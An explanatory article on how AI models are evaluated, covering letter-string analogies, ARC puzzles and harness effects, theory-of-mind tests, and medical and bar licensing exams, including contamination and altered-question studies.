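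In one story problem, a mule thinks some pears are rotten, wants to check, can't reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, a girl thinks some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, can't afford them and is disappointed. In the other story, she wants the records, can't afford them and then decides they're probably boring. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the matching story came first, but only 13 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. Webb and colleagues' own data had contained a similar gap, with 16 right against 11. The effect of rewording is less certain, because GPT-4 got only five fewer answers right and people's scores fell too.

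Lewis and Mitchell also examined a sample of wrong answers to letter-string problems. About 39% of people's errors followed some other defensible rule, such as changing i j k l to i j k e by the rule that the last letter becomes e. This was true of 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. The models more often made errors that very few people made, such as adding two letters instead of one, reversing the string or using the ordinary alphabet.

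### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled alphabets were testing counting instead of analogy, because a test-taker has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. They added that language models are notoriously bad at counting along a list, and therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs.

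Such a program would number the letters in the item above. The string b f z t becomes 6 7 8 9, and n is 10, so the last number has gone up by one. The string p d i c becomes 21 22 23 24, and raising the last number to 25 gives s.

GPT-4 did worse than people when it couldn't use code and about as well when it could. Its published error count implies that it got 70 of 120 problems right. Of the 50 wrong answers, 23 followed a valid alternative rule, close to the share Lewis and Mitchell had found in people. Results were nearly the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 probably hadn't seen the problems before. Webb and colleagues conceded that people don't write code to solve these problems, but argued that a test should still separate analogical ability from incidental demands like counting, as psychologists try to do when they test young children.

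Lewis and Mitchell replied that it is enough to see that n follows t and that s follows c, without knowing that c is the 24th letter. Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter had introduced letter strings to study analogy and had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them. Webb and colleagues also had not tried the version with code on alphabets made of symbols.

As a comprehension check, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came next in each altered alphabet, and GPT-4 always answered correctly. The simplest items seem to require only that fact, so difficulty with counting is a poor explanation of GPT-4's failures on them. It is a better explanation when the letters move two steps. On one type of problem with two-step gaps, GPT-4 could run code but didn't use it to measure the gap, and it got nine out of ten wrong.

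Some of the improvement in the experiment with code may have come from written reasoning rather than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code typically reasoned through the problem in writing first. Code also helped little where positions were not the main difficulty. When the rule was to correct an out-of-place letter, GPT-4 gave the intended answer in none of 20 cases, although 16 of its answers followed another valid rule.

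On balance, GPT-4 could do more than repeat familiar sequences, but it needed help to solve problems in an unfamiliar alphabet that most people solved unaided. None of the models in this exchange was a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers have mostly tested reasoning models on a different kind of puzzle.

### How an ARC puzzle works

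In the same 2019 paper where he criticised IQ tests for machines, Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle follows a different rule so that a programmer cannot prepare a method for them all.

An ARC puzzle begins with a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The taker works out the rule, applies it to a new grid and produces the whole resulting grid. In a simple example, the rule removes the top and bottom shapes from a grid containing several coloured shapes. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

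ARC requires no language or specialised knowledge. Chollet meant it to draw only on knowledge he considered nearly innate in people: the idea of an object, small numbers, basic geometry and relations such as "inside" or "above". It also assumes that solvers prefer simple rules, since countless complicated rules would fit any small set of examples. People see the grids as pictures, while a model usually receives them as rows of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour.

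According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI approaches scored under 20% until 2024. In that year's public contest, the best program solved about 54% of the puzzles. An early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76% on a similar set, or 88% with more computation. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

### Right grids from other rules

ARC's scoring doesn't measure how a test taker arrived at the grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models to state their rule as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of puzzles that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle concerns one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and the collection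 has 480 test grids.

When the grids were written as digits and the models could run code, o3 got 75.6% right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.4% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 55.0%. People in the earlier study got 73% right. The researchers also judged whether each stated rule was the one the puzzle's designers had intended. When the grid was right, the rule was the intended one 73% of the time for o3, 72% for Gemini, 80% for Claude and 91% for people.

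The human figure leaves out the 19% of correct grids for which a person's rule was missing or too vague to judge. If all of those count against people, their figure drops to 74%, about the same as the models'. Comparing only clear failures is safer. People gave a clearly unintended or wrong rule for about 7% of their correct grids, compared with about 27% for o3 and Gemini and 19% for Claude. People would match o3 only if nearly all of these unjudged grids also came from unintended or wrong rules, which is unlikely.

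A model may not have used its stated rule to produce its answer. But the rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, including those where both were wrong, so the rule is at least some evidence of how the model reached its answer. Rating the rules also took judgment, and pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on a sample of 192 rules.

Some of the unintended rules depended on the digits that stood for colours. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person gave roughly that rule. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occurred least often and choose the one with the second-lowest code number, which gave the right answer. The numbering is arbitrary, and a person looking at coloured squares could not have used it.

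Other rules relied on a feature that happened to accompany the intended concept. In one puzzle, the test-taker has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That works on all of this puzzle's test grids, but it would fail on a similar pile where the bottom shape filled more of its rectangle than the others did. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, only two answers were plausible, so o3 could be right about half the time with a rule unrelated to direction.

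At least one judgment against the models is unconvincing. Gemini identified cells outside a shape by checking whether they touched background that stretched to the edge of the grid. The researchers rated this rule as unintended because it replaced the idea of containment with a chain of neighbouring cells. But the rule is quite a good definition of "outside", and Evans's ANALOGY used a method no more human when it counted how often a line crossed a triangle.

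The models also differed from people in which puzzles they got wrong. People did best on puzzles that involve tidying up a messy grid, getting 89% right, while o3 got only 47%. On counting puzzles, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. Across the 16 concepts, the researchers found no significant correlation between how difficult a concept was for people and for models. Part of the reason may be that the answer to a counting puzzle is often just a short row of cells, whereas tidying up requires reproducing a large grid without error.

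### The same grids as images

People had solved ConceptARC by looking at pictures, so Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures too. Every model scored below 7% without code. Code let the models use image-processing software, and with it o3 reached 29.2%, but Claude and Gemini stayed below 7%, at 6.9% and 5.8%.

The models' stated rules were better than their grids. With images and code, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%. Many grids were wrong because the model misjudged the grid's size, put an object slightly out of place or confused colours. Scores on puzzles presented as digits can therefore overstate how well a model has grasped the intended concepts, while scores on puzzles presented as images can understate it.

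Nobody has given people the puzzles as digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might then use some of the same tricks. It is therefore too early to call the models' rules based on code numbers a strictly non-human failure. The models' sharp drop in performance on images is better evidence, since people took the puzzles in that form, but it is evidence about the models' visual perception more than their reasoning.

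### What a high score shows when the rule is a different one

Judged only on correct grids, o3 scored slightly higher than people. If a correct grid counts only when the stated rule was the intended one, o3's score drops to 55% and people's to between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their vague rules were sound.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Beger and colleagues point out that unusual patterns can be valuable, for example in protein research, and they do not call the unintended rules incorrect. A score of 76% is good evidence that o3 will solve about three quarters of similar puzzles given as digits, but weaker evidence that it can do the other things a person with that score can do, such as recognising the same idea in a photograph or explaining it to somebody else.

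Solving new puzzles is evidence that a system's rules are good enough, but only for the ways in which the puzzles vary. Within those limits, the evidence gets stronger as scores approach 100%, because a rule that relies on an accident in the examples ought to fail sooner or later. But if every puzzle encodes colours as the usual digits, no number of puzzles will expose a reliance on that code. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs of this reliance in both the original ARC and its successor.

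Testing a rule more times can reveal that it is accidental. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of three. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

The 23% is hard to interpret because the researchers did not collect people's scores. Someone who knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would complete all ten grids in only about 60% of the puzzles. But if Qwen's successes had fallen at random across the grids, it would have completed about 1% of the puzzles, so it had evidently grasped many of the rules. The models were also weak at counting, although the models in Beger and colleagues' study had done well at it. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that counting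 may be harder in the new puzzles because the test-taker has to draw the count onto the original grid. They tested only models that anyone can download, and the leading commercial models might do better.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, have had two successors. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. The winner of that year's contest, which limited computing power, scored 24%. In 2026 the best models scored above 90%. Beger and colleagues' analysis of stated rules covers only models from 2025, so it doesn't show how newer ones reach their answers.

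ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the contest's organisers, describes it as the first major change of format since 2019. It consists of small games without instructions, so the test-taker has to work out the goal and the effect of each move by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that people can solve all of the games, though not necessarily that any one person solved them all. The score takes into account how many moves a test-taker needs compared with people. Accidental rules therefore lower the score more than they did in the older puzzles, because a test-taker with a mistaken idea of the game will tend to waste moves.

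The leading models scored below 1% at first. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With another harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%.

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. OpenAI had argued for both features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of a game in which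 no leading model had got past the first.

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

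It is debatable which of Astra's scores should be compared with the human score. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter arguably gives the model something every human player already has. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because they all run under the same conditions. On that harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

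## False-belief tests and other tests of understanding minds

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what somebody else knows, wants or believes. Psychologists often test it with short stories followed by questions, and a language model can take such tests with hardly any adaptation. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, most research on theory of mind in machines has used one kind of story-based test, the false-belief test.

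### Where will Sally look?

The best-known false-belief test is the Sally-Anne task. In the version in Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Sally puts her sandwich on the table, where Anne can see it too, and leaves the room. Anne then moves it under the couch. The child has to say where the sandwich is now (correct answer "under the couch") and where Sally will look for it when she returns (correct answer "on the table").

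The question about the sandwich checks that the child has followed the story. The question about Sally is harder because the child knows where the sandwich is and has to set that knowledge aside. Very young children often say that Sally will look under the couch. A child who answers both questions correctly has probably kept Sally's belief separate from the facts, since a small child has few other ways to get both right.

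This reasoning is weaker for a language model. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system without a viewpoint of its own may have no viewpoint to set aside. A model has also been trained on far more text than any child has read, probably including many versions of this story, and could have learned from them that the characters look in the wrong place.

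Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which a child or animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and reaches for the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever its camera detects something red. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

### From nine years old to under three

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested several models on 40 false-belief stories. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, a version from January 2022 solved 70%, and GPT-3.5 solved about 90%. He compared these results with the performance of children aged three and a half, six and nine, respectively.

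A research assistant unaware of the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences, one about what Sam would see if she opened the bag and one about what she believes is in it.

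A model could get this right by assuming that the character is always mistaken, or by repeating the label. After criticism from reviewers, Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, corrected the stories and added three controls to each, in which the character should have a true belief. In these controls, Sam looks into the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn and she believes him. He also added a copy of every version with popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model solved a story only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly.

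GPT-3.5's score fell to 60% with the corrected stories and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the stories about containers and 60% of those about moved objects. Kosinski compared these scores with children's averages from 178 earlier studies and placed GPT-4 level with six-year-olds. The same comparison placed GPT-3.5 below three-year-olds, more than six years lower than the earlier estimate for the same model.

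The ages are not very reliable, because the children in those studies had not taken these items, and researchers don't usually require 16 right answers from a child before giving credit for one story. A test-taker who got each answer right 90% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, would solve only 19% of the stories. Hu and colleagues report that van Duijn and colleagues did give the same kind of test to 11 models and to children aged seven to ten, and found that models trained to follow instructions could outperform the children.

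GPT-3.5's fall from 60% to 20% is more informative than the ages. In about two thirds of the stories where it seemed to recognise a false belief, it made at least one mistake when the character knew the truth.

### A see-through bag and a trusted friend

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, found the same weakness before Kosinski added these controls. He altered two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. One was about Sam's bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out. The percentages below are the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to its answers about what the character believes.

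| Change to the story | Sensible answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate on the label's account | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam about the popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | New place | Old place, 94% |
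| The cat is on the containers, not in them | New place | Old place, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | New place | Old place, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | New place | Old place, 99% |

Small differences in the prompt also affected the answers. When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, after the story about the transparent bag, its most likely answer was popcorn. Ullman had originally reported chocolate for this sentence too, apparently because he had typed an extra space between two sentences.

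Kosinski replied that eight examples from two of his 40 stories were anecdotes, and that no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent. He also recalled an intelligence test on which underprivileged children failed a question because they did not know what a regatta was. GPT-3.5 might likewise have failed because it did not understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for this when they altered the story step by step. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. But trouble with transparency can't explain why GPT-3.5 ignored the friend's advice, or predicted that Mark would look in the basket for a cat he had put in the box himself.

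Some of the altered stories are less clear than they look. All four about the cat keep a sentence saying that John, or both men, didn't know what had happened in the room. This fits badly with a phone call in which Mark told John what he was about to do. Ullman assumed people would cope with his changes but did not test them on anyone.

Strachan and colleagues later gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, about 50 per item. The GPT models again did badly, but people also failed on half of the alterations. The researchers could not tell whether people had stuck to the familiar plot or had not thought about things like transparency. Either way, only the models' failures on alterations that people handled well can count as non-human.

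### The tactless friend

The altered stories were a side experiment in a broader comparison by Strachan and colleagues, who recruited 1,907 people in all. In the main part, about 50 people took each of five tests, and each model took each test 15 times. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints (such as remarking on the heat to get someone to open a window), "strange stories" about things like white lies, and faux pas. Four of the tests were already public, so the researchers wrote new items for them to guard against contamination.

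| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Like people, near perfect | Like people, near perfect | Like people, near perfect |
| Irony | Better than people | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better than people | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better than people | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse than people | Worse | Better |

The faux pas results are odd, since the model that was weakest overall outscored people and the strongest did not. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test-taker has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but tended to answer that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 answers from the GPT models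 said that the speaker had known.

GPT-4's answer is correct if taken literally. People conclude that Lisa didn't know, since friends are rarely so rude on purpose. To find out whether GPT-4 could draw this conclusion, Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly.

This result could still have come from a bias towards answering "didn't know", which was right every time. The researchers therefore wrote six more stories, each in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that the speaker didn't know, or gave no hint. They gave these to 900 people as well as to the models. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. LLaMA2 answered the version without a hint much like the one suggesting that the speaker knew, so its better-than-human score on the original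 test probably came partly from a tendency to answer "didn't know".

GPT-4's low score on faux pas therefore came mostly from its tendency not to commit to an answer. When the new stories gave no hint, it also said that it could not tell in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 from people. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this tendency comes from OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

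### Mouldy crisps

All of these tests ask about what a character knows or has in mind, or come close to it. In ordinary life, people have to notice for themselves that somebody's knowledge matters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories to test whether models do this, using language models for the first drafts. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The test then has three questions:

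- Does Mary know about the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. The last four models in this selection are reasoning models.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
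| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% on the judgment question is too far below 50% to be the result of guessing. It usually condemned people for ignoring something they couldn't have known. A young child makes a similar mistake about Sally, but the child also gets the direct question about Sally's belief wrong. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the character was unaware, but then judged her as if she knew. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgment question on three models, including GPT-4o, and all three still scored below 50%.

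Telling a model to think step by step did not solve the problem. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because of the snake, but did not consider how the neighbour could have known about it.

Gu and colleagues found that reminding the model of its own answer about what the character knew helped more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and 84.1% for judging it, so its main difficulty seems to have been applying the relevant fact. GPT-4o's judgment score rose only to 42.2%, so it had some further difficulty.

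Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions, which makes this a better candidate for a non-human failure than most of the altered false-belief stories. The size of the difference is harder to interpret because the researchers kept a story only if three crowdworkers all approved it. They discarded about two thirds of the drafts, so the remaining stories are unusually clear to people.

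This gap also appears outside these stories, and is a special case of the gap between defining a concept and applying it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a corresponding distinction between "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will do, and "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting to a partner. It cites experiments by Riemer and colleagues in which models that were good at predicting were not necessarily good at adapting.

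### What newer models pass

In Kosinski's revised study, GPT-4 passed items closely resembling three of Ullman's altered ones. It completed the sentence correctly 99.6% of the time when Sam's cousin had told her about the popcorn, and 88.5% of the time when Sam had looked into the bag before reading the label. It also correctly predicted where John would look after Mark had phoned him.

These versions are somewhat easier than the ones GPT-3.5 failed. The cousin phones at the end of the story, whereas in Ullman's version the trusted friend speaks at the beginning and Sam reads the misleading label last. Ullman had found that this order strongly affected GPT-3.5. The model also does not have to infer that the character can see through transparent plastic, because the character looks into an open bag.

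Reasoning models have improved further. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports large gains since 2023 and attributes them mainly to greater general capability and partly to reasoning, which seems to make models less sensitive to changes in the test items. An overall gain doesn't show that a reasoning model passes any particular one of the eight altered stories. Even a pass on all eight would now be weak evidence, because the stories have been on the web since 2023 and developers can train on them. Ullman expected this problem and apologised to future researchers in a footnote.

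The SimpleToM results are a reason not to assume steady progress. GPT-5, the newest of the models above, did worse than o1-preview on both behaviour and judgment. Newer models may have closed the gap.

### Refutation or partial ability?

Ullman argues that a few telling failures should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to say it is 99% of the way to being able to multiply, because the failure suggests it has memorised a multiplication table. A different view, closer to Kosinski's, is that many passes and some failures are what we should expect from a partial ability.

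The pattern of failures can help to decide between these readings. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would pass the false-belief stories and fail the true-belief controls, in which the character knows the truth. GPT-3.5's results fit much of this pattern, so its failures are good evidence against treating its earlier passes as understanding. GPT-4 got all the controls right in three quarters of the stories, whereas a model making that assumption would have failed every true-belief control. Partial ability is a better description of GPT-4's result, at least for stories of this kind.

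Neither pattern reveals how the model reached its answers. Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from confusing whether models give the same answers as people with whether they use the same mental steps. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends borrowing from animal research, as Mitchell does. It calls for tests that rule out learned associations and for conclusions based on several kinds of evidence.

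Calling an ability partial is also not much use unless one can say which part is missing, since any mixture of passes and failures would fit that description. GPT-5's average of 67.7% over the three SimpleToM questions is less informative than its separate scores, which allow a more specific prediction. If asked whether a shopper knows about the mould, it will almost certainly be right, but if asked whether she was reasonable to buy the crisps, it will probably say she was not.

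## Medical and legal licensing exams

A licensing exam helps decide who may treat patients or represent clients, whereas a child's result on a false-belief test rarely has consequences. Candidates also take licensing exams after long training. Japan's national medical exam is for graduates of six-year medical programs, and Polish doctors take their specialist exam only after training in the specialty. By then, candidates have usually dealt with patients under supervisors who could correct or stop them.

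In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) list skills that written medical exams do not cover, including taking a patient's history, carrying out a physical examination, communicating uncertainty and deciding with incomplete information. The exams can leave these out because candidates practise them elsewhere in their training, and a pass certifies that they also have the necessary knowledge. A language model that passes has shown much of that knowledge but hasn't been through the rest of the training.

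Exams also take more basic knowledge for granted. For example, the computer scientist Ernest Davis told VentureBeat that a biology exam won't ask whether every animal is born, lives for a while and dies, because students already know this, but that anyone running a barnyard needs to know it too.

### The Japanese medical exam

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave the Japanese exam to four leading models of 2025. They used 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams, 203 of them with images. They sorted the questions by difficulty, using a preparatory school's published statistics on students' answers. At least 90% of medical students had answered the easy questions correctly, and fewer than 70% the difficult ones.

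| Model | Easy | Moderate | Difficult | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 87.2% | 96.1% |
| Grok-4 | 98.2% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 95.6% |

All four models passed both exams under the official scoring rules. About 90% of medical students also pass, but the models scored far higher than the students on the difficult questions. The models' scores are also well above the 89.2% that the same group measured for GPT-4o in 2024 and the average of about 81% that a review reported for GPT-4 across several countries' licensing exams.

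The models did worst on the questions that students found hardest, unlike on some word puzzles, where the order of difficulty was reversed. Some of their mistakes were odd, such as choosing several answers to a question that allowed only one. They also confused left and right in X-rays and CT images, which seems like a quite human mistake because such images conventionally show the patient's left on the viewer's right.

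Memorising the questions can't explain much of the models' performance. Japan's health ministry published the 2025 questions and answers on 28 April 2025, after the stated end of all four models' training data. By the paper's counts, the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on that exam, and none did significantly worse than on the 2019 exam. The models have probably seen many similar questions, as have students who practise on old papers.

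An arithmetic error seems to explain most of why Liu and colleagues found the models nearly perfect on general medical knowledge and weaker on clinical questions. The paper lists 300 general and 493 clinical questions but calculates the percentages from totals of 293 and 497. With the right totals, GPT-5 scored 96.7% on general questions instead of 99.0%, and 96.1% on clinical ones. Claude and Gemini did slightly better on the clinical questions than on the general ones. These scores give little support to the idea that models have learned the textbook but lack clinical judgment.

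### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

The best-known result in law is still GPT-4's. OpenAI claimed in 2023 that the model had placed "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam (Tech Brew, 2024). According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito reported that GPT-4 had scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. That score is above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

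Examiners don't release bar results as percentiles, as Fast Company Middle East points out, so GPT-4's rank is an estimate. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that its score is close to the 90th percentile when compared with results from the February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and these repeat takers score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez therefore also estimated GPT-4's rank in other groups.

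| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | Near 90th | Not given |
| July candidates in Illinois | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and only the comparison group changes. The last row is the most relevant to whether GPT-4 knows as much law as a lawyer, and it shows that GPT-4 was about average overall but poor at essays. Its essay rank was below its overall rank in every row, so it must have done better on the other parts of the exam. This is a reason for caution about legal work, which involves much more writing than answering multiple-choice questions.

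The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject the recalculation's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, and the estimates for first-time candidates rest on statistical assumptions. But the "top 10%" figure clearly depended on an unusually weak comparison group, whatever the exact percentile.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to GPT-4's exam results for another reason, contamination. VentureBeat reported that their case relied on programming problems from the contest website Codeforces. GPT-4 did very well on problems from before 2021, when OpenAI had gathered its training data, and much worse on more recent ones. Given only a problem's title, it could sometimes produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

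This is good evidence that GPT-4 had memorised some programming problems, but weaker evidence about the bar exam. ABA Journal reports that GPT-4 took the July 2022 exam, which was not yet available when OpenAI collected the training data. Narayanan answers that a model trained on most of the internet doesn't need the exact question, because "there will be something very close to it" in the data. But human candidates also rely on practice questions, and examiners don't object. It matters whether practice has taught the test-taker the law or only the usual form of the answer, and an exam score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

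Narayanan also argued that bar exams put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills that are hard to measure in a standardised test. This objection would hold even if GPT-4 had never seen any of the questions. He would rather study professionals who use language models in their jobs.

Mitchell ran a small test with altered questions after the press reported that ChatGPT could pass business-school exams. She found that rewording a problem slightly could substantially change ChatGPT's performance. Most of the larger experiments have used medical exams.

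### When the right answer is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". In one, the right answer had been "Reassurance", so someone who knows that the patient only needs reassurance should reject the remaining options and choose the new one.

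A clinician checked the changed questions, and the researchers kept the 68 in which "None of the other answers" was now correct. They told all six models to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Net loss, out of 68 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 18, 23 and 25 |
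| Llama 3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

The third row combines three models because the paper's text and table differ on which model lost 18 questions, which lost 23 and which lost 25. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. The figures are rough because there are so few questions, and DeepSeek-R1's true loss could plausibly be from 3 to 19 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons about medicine should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning stays the same. But the changed questions are harder. Recognising the right answer is enough in the original version, but when that answer is missing, the test-taker has to be sure that each of the others is wrong. Someone who judged each of three wrong options correctly 90% of the time would be right about all three only 73% of the time, if the mistakes were independent.

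Medical questions also often ask for the *best* next step. If that step is no longer among the options, a sensible doctor might choose the second best. This may be why the clinician rejected almost a third of the changed questions.

Giving the changed questions to doctors or medical students could settle the matter, but Bedi and colleagues had no human participants. Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2025) considered doing so in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*. Nine medical physicists had already taken the original version of their 100-question exam on the physics of radiotherapy, and OpenAI's o1-preview beat the physicists' majority vote on that version. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer to every question, all five models did much worse.

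The researchers did not give this version to people, who would quickly have noticed that the answer was always "None of the above". The models could not use this pattern, because each question was a separate query. Mixing a few changed questions into an ordinary exam would easily avoid this problem. Until somebody does that, it is unclear how much harder such questions are for people, and the models' lower scores don't count as a non-human failure.

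Some of the loss also depended on how the models were told to answer. When Wang and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain its reasoning first and then work step by step, its score on the changed questions that involved mathematics rose from 24% to 68%. The same instruction changed the scores of o1-preview and GPT-4o by only about one percentage point.

### The same question in seven formats

A stricter test of a model's knowledge is whether it gives the same answer when only the layout changes. For Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, 11 models answered about 3,150 medical questions in seven formats:

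- the original multiple-choice question
- the right answer always in position D
- no letters in front of the options
- Roman numerals in place of letters
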